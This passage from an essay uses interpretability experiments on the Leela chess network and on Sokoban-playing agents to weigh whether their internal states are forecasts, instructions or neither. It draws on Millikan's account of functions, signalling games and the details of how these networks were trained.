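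A defender of the instruction view could accept that, in a ResNet, only arrows about to take effect are instructions. Or they could argue that an arrow gets its function from the type it belongs to. On Millikan's account, an acorn that lands on a road still has the function of growing into an oak, because other acorns have done so. A distant arrow might likewise belong to a type whose function is to get boxes pushed, even though this arrow will never do so.

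The comparison with acorns is weak because some acorns grow, whereas distant arrows in a ResNet never guide the pushes they represent. Treating near and distant arrows as one type requires another reason, such as evidence that later layers use both in the same way. The successful edits do not provide such a reason, because Bush and colleagues repeated them at every step while they were needed. In a network without memory, an edit made once can affect a later push only by changing what happens on the board.

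After two billion steps of training, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels and the DRC solved 76.6%. The 57.6% drop from erasing the DRC's stored arrows would leave it at about 19% if the drop is in percentage points, or 32% if it is a share of the original rate. Either way, the DRC without its stored arrows does much worse than a network that never had any. Sokoban does not require that much memory, so the DRC must have come to depend on it. The comparison is rough, since the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters and can do more computation in sequence before each move.

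### Learning to match a search

The state on h4 can't easily guide the rook because Leela lacks the necessary memory, and Leela's training makes it unlikely that this is the state's function.

As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the training games come from a version of Leela playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and a second output, the value estimate, predicts the result from each position the search reaches. The search returns more often to moves that look promising, and the program plays the move with the most visits. If *N*(*m*) is the number of visits to move *m*, the target for the policy network is

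π(*m*) = *N*(*m*) / Σ *N*

where the sum covers all the legal moves. If *p*(*m*) is the probability that the network gives to the move, training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ π(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

The slope of this loss with respect to a move's score is *p*(*m*) − π(*m*). Suppose the search spends 90% of its visits on the knight move and the network gives that move a probability of 10%. The slope is then −0.8, so training raises the score by adjusting all the weights that contributed to it, including those that produce the activity on h4 and carry it to g6.

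The training target concerns only White's present move. The state on h4 therefore survived training because it helped the network anticipate the search, and it could help whether or not the rook ever moved. By Millikan's definitions, this gives the state a descriptive function.

This also answers the indirect argument for instructions, because training did not reward the earlier state for leading to later positions where the rook move was right. Games in which White played the knight move may have supplied such positions, but training on them taught the network to play the rook move when it was available.

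The function extends to positions that never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. So Leela fails these puzzles by the standard of its own training, even though it probably never trained on them, and Millikan's theory needs a standard of this kind.

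In normal play, the policy network again guides a search, which may reach the position after the capture and consider the rook move. The network evaluates that position in a new pass, so even then the state on h4 from the first pass does not direct the rook.

The value estimate might complicate this account. It is trained to predict the final result of the game, which depends on whether White finds the checkmate. If the value estimate uses the state on h4, this training would favour content about what White will play as well as which moves would be strong. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, so their experiments do not show whether the value estimate uses that state.

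### Learning from reward

The Sokoban agents learned from the consequences of their own moves. Besides the 1 point for each box on a target and the 10 for finishing the level, they lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target. The cost of each step was 0.1 points in the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues but only 0.01 in those of Bush and colleagues. Both groups discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the 10 points for finishing a level 30 steps later count for

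10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0

points now. That is still four times the immediate reward for getting one box onto a target.

Training of this kind makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow exceed the network's estimate. In the corridor levels, pushing the first box aside brings no immediate reward and uses up a step. Training can favour that push only because the agent later walks through the corridor and is rewarded for moving the other box. Those later pushes therefore help to explain why training kept the arrows, whereas the rook's arrival on h4 had no such role in training Leela's policy.

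Butlin (2022) draws a similar distinction in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (learning to match given answers) are not. Both meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for. In Butlin's account, it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode, while supervised systems only learn to respond better to each input.

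The DRC and the ResNet agents are clearly reinforcement learners. Leela's policy network is harder to classify. Researchers usually call the whole process of self-play and search reinforcement learning, but the search evaluates moves by their consequences, and the policy network learns to reproduce the search's result for one position at a time. On Butlin's distinction, that makes the policy network more like a supervised system, even if the complete chess program is an agent.

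An agent can contain forecasts as well as instructions, so knowing that a network is an agent doesn't settle what any one of its internal states represents. The DRC was also trained to predict its future rewards, and errors in those predictions adjusted the same layers that hold the arrows. If the path channels developed partly because they improved the predictions, they have a descriptive function as well as a directive one.

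Nobody has separated these influences, but researchers could do so by training a DRC in which errors in the reward estimate adjust only the final weights that compute it, so that the shared layers learn only from the choice of actions. If the usual path channels still appeared, their role in guiding action would be enough to explain them. If the channels were weaker or less accurate at long range, the demand for accurate reward estimates probably helps to shape them in normal training.

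Bush and colleagues report that their training traced errors back through at most 20 steps of stored activity, yet some arrows appear much earlier than that before the pushes they guide. Training could not directly connect an arrow stored 40 steps before a push with that push. Since the same kernels operate at every step, the network may have learned to store arrows over shorter intervals and then done so over longer ones. The distant arrows would then get their function from the mechanism that produces them, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does.

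### Whether gradient descent confers functions

All this assumes that training can give a network's parts functions in Millikan's sense. Both networks learned by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. For a weight *w* and a step size η, the basic rule is

*w*′ = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

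Training arguably gives parts of a network functions, because each new weight depends on how the old one affected performance. After many updates, a kernel that extends routes has its present form because extending routes improved performance. Training looks like a form of learning, which Millikan accepts can produce functions.

One objection is that nothing reproduces during training. Natural selection acts on a population whose members leave different numbers of descendants, but gradient descent repeatedly alters a single network. A supporter can answer that each weight, after each update, is a slightly changed copy of its previous version, so there is a line of descent even without a population. Whether this is enough depends on how strictly one reads Millikan's requirement that things of a type continue to be reproduced.

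Another objection is that a gene spreads because of what it did in animals that carried it, whereas gradient descent strengthens a weight because a slightly larger, untried value would have helped. This objection applies more to the weight's first appearance than to its later history, because once a mechanism is working, its actual contribution to the output affects every later adjustment. In Sokoban, the rewards also come from moves the agent actually made.

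The most practical problem is that useless parts can survive training. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, so basic gradient descent doesn't change it. Finding a mechanism in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has a function. Better evidence would show that training built up the mechanism because of what it does.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) provide part of this for the competition that selects one direction for a box. In copies of the network saved during training, they compared the average weight from each direction to itself, *s*, with the average weight from one direction to another, *r*:

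(*s* − *r*) / (|*s*| + |*r*|)

The result is +1 when each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. It was about −1 during the first 10 million steps, when the weights were still close to zero, and reached +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights then kept growing without changing the pattern.

This shows that training created and strengthened the mechanism, but not that it did so because the mechanism settles which way a box will go. A more informative test would be to remove the competition from a saved copy and continue training. If the mechanism returned as the agent's choices improved, its effect on those choices would be a good explanation of why training produces it. The main studies of Leela's look-ahead examined finished networks, so they provide no comparable history for L12H12.

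If gradient descent does not confer functions, neither network has content in Millikan's sense. People do copy networks that play well, which is closer to ordinary selection, but they copy the whole network. This could give its parts the function of helping to win, which is too general to distinguish a left arrow from a right one. Other accounts of content would still be available, such as Ward's test, which depends on what a state can cause and in how many ways, not on how the state arose.

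### What each view should say about the networks

If training does confer functions, the views have different commitments for the three kinds of network.

| View | State on h4 in Leela | Distant arrow in a ResNet | Stored arrow in the DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The rook move would be strong after the capture | The agent will make this push | The agent will make this push |
| Instruction | At most, prefer the knight move | Make this push, but only if near and distant arrows form one type | Make this push when it is due |
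| Both at once | A description of the later move that also directs the present one | A description of the later push that also directs the present move | A description and an instruction with the same push as their object |
| No content about the future | A step in scoring the present moves | A step in choosing the present move | A stored cause of the later push |

The forecast view is easiest to defend for Leela, because a forecast doesn't have to last after it has been used. For the DRC, a defender of the view has to explain why a state that training kept because it produced pushes should count only as a description of those pushes. Pointing to the estimate of future reward would help, but this shows at most that the arrows are also used as descriptions.

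The instruction view, by contrast, fits the DRC's memory and rewards, but its defenders should drop the claim that Leela's state directs the third move. Those who think the states are both forecasts and instructions can treat the two networks differently, as Millikan does with the hen's call and human intentions. For the DRC, they still need evidence that training shaped the arrows for their descriptive use and that this use is not a by-product of guiding the agent.

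People who think the states have no content can accept every result about memory and training. But they have to hold that an arrow that has no effect until an earlier push is made, and then takes effect at the right square, is only a delayed trigger. That claim is doubtful for the box arrows if they pass Ward's test.

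## Cases where the forecast and the action come apart

When the Sokoban agent pushes a box the way its arrow points, the arrow could be either a correct forecast or an instruction the agent followed. A probe that predicts 90% of the pushes would score equally well whether the arrows forecast those pushes or caused them. To tell the two apart, we need cases where the arrow and the action differ, so that we can ask whether the forecast was wrong or the agent failed to follow an instruction.

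### Information about the situation and about the act

Philosophers study this problem in signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the situation and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both do well if the act suits the situation. Suppose the sender sees rain or sun, and the receiver takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Once they have settled on a code, the signal for rain could mean "it is raining" or "take the umbrella".

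For Lewis, a signal is a description if the receiver must work out what to do about it, an instruction if the sender has already worked that out, and neutral if neither has any choice. Simon Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) develops this idea in a model where either the sender or the receiver may deliberate. Every part of the Sokoban network responds to its input in a fixed way, so strictly speaking all its signals would be neutral. But if tracing and pruning routes counts as deliberation, most of it happens before an arrow settles, so a settled arrow would be an instruction.

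Kevin Zollman's *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011) looks for the difference in slightly richer games than Lewis's. Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein, in *Pain Signals Are Predominantly Imperative* (2016), compare two amounts of information. They argue that pain mainly directs, because a pain signal carries more information about the response than about the state of the body. The usual measure of how much one thing *X* tells about another thing *Y* is their mutual information, in bits:

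*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

Suppose the better route for a box goes left on half of all boards and right on the other half. The arrow always points along the better route, and the agent always follows the arrow. "Arrow left, route left" then has a probability of 0.5, but would have a probability of 0.25 if arrow and route were independent, so it contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. "Arrow right, route right" contributes the same, so the arrow carries 1 bit about the route. It also carries 1 bit about the push.

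Now suppose the agent goes against the arrow 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. Each matching pair of arrow and push has a probability of 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05, so the information about the push falls to

0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

| Arrow and agent | Bits about the better route | Bits about the push |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow always right, agent always follows it | 1 | 1 |
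| Arrow always right, agent follows it 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Arrow right 90% of the time, agent always follows it | 0.53 | 1 |

By Martínez and Klein's standard, the arrow is mainly a forecast in the second row and mainly an instruction in the third. In the first row, which is closest to the Sokoban agent's normal behaviour, it is equally a forecast and an instruction.

The measure is hard to apply to a network even when the amounts differ. At the first step, the board alone determines the network's activity, including the arrows. If the "situation" is the whole board, no arrow can carry more information about the push than about the situation, so nothing in the network could count as mainly directive. We can avoid this by sorting boards into coarser groups, as the example does, but the answer then depends on how we group them.

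A deeper difficulty is that, on the plain forecast reading, the arrow describes the same push that it directs, so the two amounts of mutual information are equal in every row. Mutual information also can't establish direction of fit, because the arrow carries as much information about the push as the push does about the arrow. Direction of fit depends on whether the arrow or the push is wrong in the 10% of cases where they differ.

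### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

In some positions, Leela has information about a winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 of them by reading a preferred move from every layer of the network.

Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps add something to the existing activity and then rescale the result:

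new activity = rescale(α × old activity + contribution)

where α is a constant. To read the preferred move after layer 10, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and applied Leela's normal output step to all 64 squares. They did not train a separate reader for each layer. Such a reader would learn to reproduce the final output, and so would hide the disagreements they wanted to find. The method involves some choices, such as whether to keep the constants that later layers add, but this one changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

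In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those Leela solves. Among the 8,648 puzzles, the right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, about half of those on the third move.

The evidence suggests that luck is not the main reason a layer ranks the right move first in the forgotten puzzles, although having so many layers to read from makes a lucky ranking more likely. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step displaces it. The patching and probing experiments also still show signs of look-ahead. In one puzzle, cutting the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in head L12H12 lowered the right move's probability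 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

That connection is only part of the explanation. Sandmann and colleagues also looked at forgotten puzzles where patching shows look-ahead and the right move ranks first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection knocked the right move out of first place in 29.9% of them, so in most cases other information was enough to keep it there.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output, which estimates the result of the game, gives the player to move in the puzzle a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by running the network on the position after each move. The estimates therefore show that Leela can recognise the better position once it arises, but not that the value output conflicted with the choice of move during the pass in which Leela chose it.

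### The effect of a preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers give higher probability to safe moves. They tested this with an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety using hand-written formulas. For each layer, they calculated the average change in each score, weighted by the probabilities the layer gives to the possible moves. If a layer gives a 60% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, the average change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points. The late layers gave more weight to protecting White's king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

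The researchers then pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats in the second-to-last layer worked best. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general collection, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the change releases solutions the network has already found. The change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the same collection for which no layer had ranked the right moves first. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making Leela less cautious would help with some puzzles even if the network had computed nothing about the later moves. Still, the higher rate on forgotten puzzles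 suggests that the earlier solutions matter.

### False, unfulfilled, or true of a line that White did not play

Suppose Leela had played a quiet move in the knight puzzle while the usual activity on h4 remained. Whether that activity was wrong depends on what it represented.

| Reading of the state on h4 | Result when Leela plays the quiet move |
|---|---|
| The rook will move to h4 | False |
| If the knight moves and the pawn captures, the rook move will be strong | True |
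| White has a winning line through h4 | True |
| Move the rook to h4 when the time comes | The time never comes |
| Prefer the knight move | Unfulfilled |

The search behind Leela's training target favours the right move in nearly all of these puzzles, so training on one of them would raise that move's score and strengthen whatever supports it, including the information from the third move's square. Training would therefore reinforce the state even though it would be wrong as a forecast of what White will play. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the output read from the second-to-last layer is closer to the target than the final output is, so the error is mostly in what the last layer does with the information.

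The conditional forecast explains this most easily. Someone can correctly believe that a shortcut exists and still take the main road because the shortcut looks dangerous. After the right first move in these puzzles, Leela would find the solver's later moves, so the conditional forecast is usually correct whether it concerns the best third move or the one Leela would play.

Those who think the state both describes and directs can say that its description is true but its instruction isn't followed, as when a hen calls her chicks to food that is really there and they stay where they are. But Millikan's chicks have nothing to weigh the call against, while Leela's last layers combine the information about the rook with a preference for safety. That makes the state look more like evidence for a decision than a call to act. On the pure instruction view, Leela produced an instruction and then overrode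 it, which is possible but explains little. Those who deny that the state has content would say that one influence on the score outweighed another, and nothing in these puzzles rules that out.

Cruz compared two hand-made positions. In the first, Leela missed two ways to give checkmate on the third move. L12H12 still gave its largest weights to the squares involved, but those weights were small. When Cruz altered the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the checkmates, and the head's weights on those squares became much larger. If the head's weights reflected only which third moves were strong, making other moves less attractive should not affect them so much. But altering the position changes many things at once, so this result is only a reason to check whether the information about the third move grows stronger as Leela comes closer to choosing a line.

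### The opponent's replies

A state on White's turn that corresponds to Black's reply should be the clearest case of a forecast, because White cannot make Black's move. Even in training games, where Leela plays both sides, it chooses Black's move in a separate pass, after the activity from White's turn is gone, so that activity cannot direct the reply.

In puzzles where the first five moves land on five different squares, Cruz's probes could read the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, usually best at layer 13. The result for the second move is less impressive because the probe also did fairly well on that move in a network with random weights. When Cruz patched the squares of the second and fourth moves, however, it had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any type of puzzle where those squares were distinct from the others.

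In most of the original puzzles, Black captures on the square where White has just moved, so the effects of the two moves are hard to separate. Jenner and colleagues checked the puzzles where the squares differ, and the square Black moved to was still not especially important, so the overlap does not explain this result.

They suggest two other explanations. One is that Black's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, which they chose partly because the reply is nearly forced. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the original board and the altered one. If Black would obviously make the same capture on both, the copied activity contains the same reply, so patching changes nothing.

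The other explanation is that losing track of Black's best reply would not make White's move look worse. If a player assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, the value of a first move *m*₁ is

*V*(*m*₁) = min over *m*₂ of *V*(*m*₁, *m*₂)

Suppose White's first move gives White an 80% chance of winning if Black captures and 95% if Black does anything else. The move is then worth 80%, because Black's best reply is to capture. A network that failed to account for the capture would value the move at 95%. An experiment that measures only how far patching lowers the odds of the right move would not detect this increase.

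Cruz adds that patching can miss effects that pass through many parts of the network. All these explanations are compatible with Leela using the opponent's replies, but none shows that it does. On Millikan's account, a state that nothing uses does not describe anything, however well a probe can read it. So the forecast view explains why the network might contain information about Black's moves, but these results do not establish that the information is a forecast. The instruction view gives no direct reason to expect this information, though its defenders accept that instructions have to work alongside descriptions.

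A better test would alter the board so that Black has a strong new reply to the sacrifice, then copy only the activity on that reply's target square into the original run. If Leela uses information about replies, it should then give the sacrifice a lower probability. Repeating the test with a harmless reply on the same square would show whether the strength of the reply caused the drop.

Cruz also found that the fourth move was harder to read than the fifth. If Leela worked through the line one move at a time, we would expect uncertainty about the fourth move, Black's second reply, to make White's fifth move at least as uncertain. Perhaps the fifth move is often a threat that works against several replies, so Leela can represent it without representing which reply comes first. That would fit a state that means "this move will be strong" better than one that represents a single future game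 in order. Cruz suggests, more cautiously, that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty.

### Sokoban plans after the editing stops

In Sokoban, researchers can create a conflict by giving the agent a worse plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) stopped imposing such a plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

If the imposed arrows were forecasts, they were false, but it is hard to explain the network's change to them as a correction. Suppose the arrows send a box along a route of 12 pushes when eight would do. If the network keeps them, the agent will probably take the long route and the arrows will be accurate. They become inaccurate only because the network replaces them. Either set of arrows would have been accurate if kept, so accuracy doesn't explain the switch to the shorter route. If the arrows are instructions, replacing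 them makes sense because the shorter route is better.

This supports the instruction view. It also supports the view that arrows are both forecasts and instructions, as long as their role in guiding the agent determines how the network revises them. When a person changes an intention, her expectation changes too, but usually because she has found something better to do. The plain forecast view could explain the revision only by adding that the arrows have to forecast the behaviour of an agent that looks for better routes, and in this network that search consists largely of revising the arrows.

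The argument assumes that the network replaced the imposed plan because it was worse. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at each step, and they suggest that the original route may have survived on other squares and spread back when the editing stopped. The final plan would then be better only because the network's original plan was better than the imposed one.

Researchers could separate these explanations by imposing a better plan than the network's own. They would choose levels where the agent normally takes a long route and edit a shorter route into every relevant square for a few steps. If the network returned to its original route when the editing stopped, it would only be restoring old activity. If it kept the better plan but dropped equally complete worse ones, the plan's quality would explain the difference.

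Edits to a box's arrow often failed when the new direction led to an obvious dead end, but the success rates do not show that the dead ends caused the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that contradictory activity on other squares could also have caused them.

If the resistance is real, whether an edited arrow produces a push can depend on the rest of the plan. On the instruction view, the arrow on the box's square conflicts with arrows further along, which override it. The same resistance would occur if the network treats the later part of its plan as settled and avoids a push that would make it impossible. A simple trigger would not be sensitive to the later steps, but several triggers that suppress one another might be. To test whether the later steps matter, researchers could impose the same push towards a wall in two versions of a level, one with the box's target along that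 wall and one with it elsewhere. They would also have to edit the rest of the route to fit the push, so that leftover arrows could not cause the resistance.

### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues changed the board during the game instead of editing the network. When they added a wall across a box's planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five examples they show. In one, the target was directly below the box, and the new route went right, down, left and up.

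A new wall across the route doesn't help to choose between the views, because it makes the old arrows wrong on all of them. The forecast is false, the agent can't follow the instruction, and the route is no longer open. Removing a wall is more informative. If a shorter route opens and the network ignores it, the old arrows can still be accurate forecasts, and the agent can still follow them as instructions. They would be wrong only if they meant that each push was the best available.

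Timing may help explain why the network switched to the new route in only three of the five levels. It switched in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step and in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, but not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five levels are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if routes become harder to replace as they settle. The two failures are evidence against reading the arrows as claims about the best push. The three successes, like the recovery from imposed plans, are hard to explain as corrections to a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

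The difference between adding and removing walls may come from how each change affects the old route. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined, negative values appear at obstacles, so a new wall would weaken the old route directly. Removing a wall leaves the old route untouched, and the new route still has to grow, connect the box to the target and outcompete the old one where their directions differ.

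One experiment could distinguish this explanation from Bush and colleagues' suggestion that the network stops searching once a route is complete. Researchers would have to remove a wall and, in the same network, cut the connections through which one direction suppresses another. If a second route then appeared beside the old one, competition between directions had been suppressing it; otherwise, the network had probably stopped searching.

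### Boards without an agent

Bush and colleagues show five Sokoban levels with no agent on the board. In each, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. The arrows for these pushes don't correspond to any action, because there is no agent to push the boxes.

These arrows are false as plain forecasts, and there is nobody to follow them as instructions. If an arrow means "when a box is here, the agent will push it this way", the arrow under a box is false, because nobody pushes the box. The arrows further along are not clearly false, because no box ever reaches their squares. If the arrows only describe routes that walls do not block, they can all be true.

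Bush and colleagues take these levels as evidence that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets, whatever else is on the board. This claim is about how the network makes its arrows, and it fits all three kinds of content, since a network could produce forecasts or instructions even with no agent for them to apply to. It also fits the view that the arrows have no content, because the kernels that extend routes respond to boxes, targets and walls, and can work without an agent. These boards are therefore less useful for deciding between the views than they first appear.

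In some of these levels, the arrows later disappeared, which made the network's forecast more accurate, since no box was going to move. A network that used its arrows as forecasts might drop them when the pushes didn't happen. However, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that holding an agent still at the start of a level stopped helping after a while, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Many identical pictures in a row may therefore disturb the network's activity even when there is an agent. Researchers could test this by holding an agent still for as long as the arrows lasted on the boards without one. If the arrows disappeared there too, the missing agent would not be the reason.
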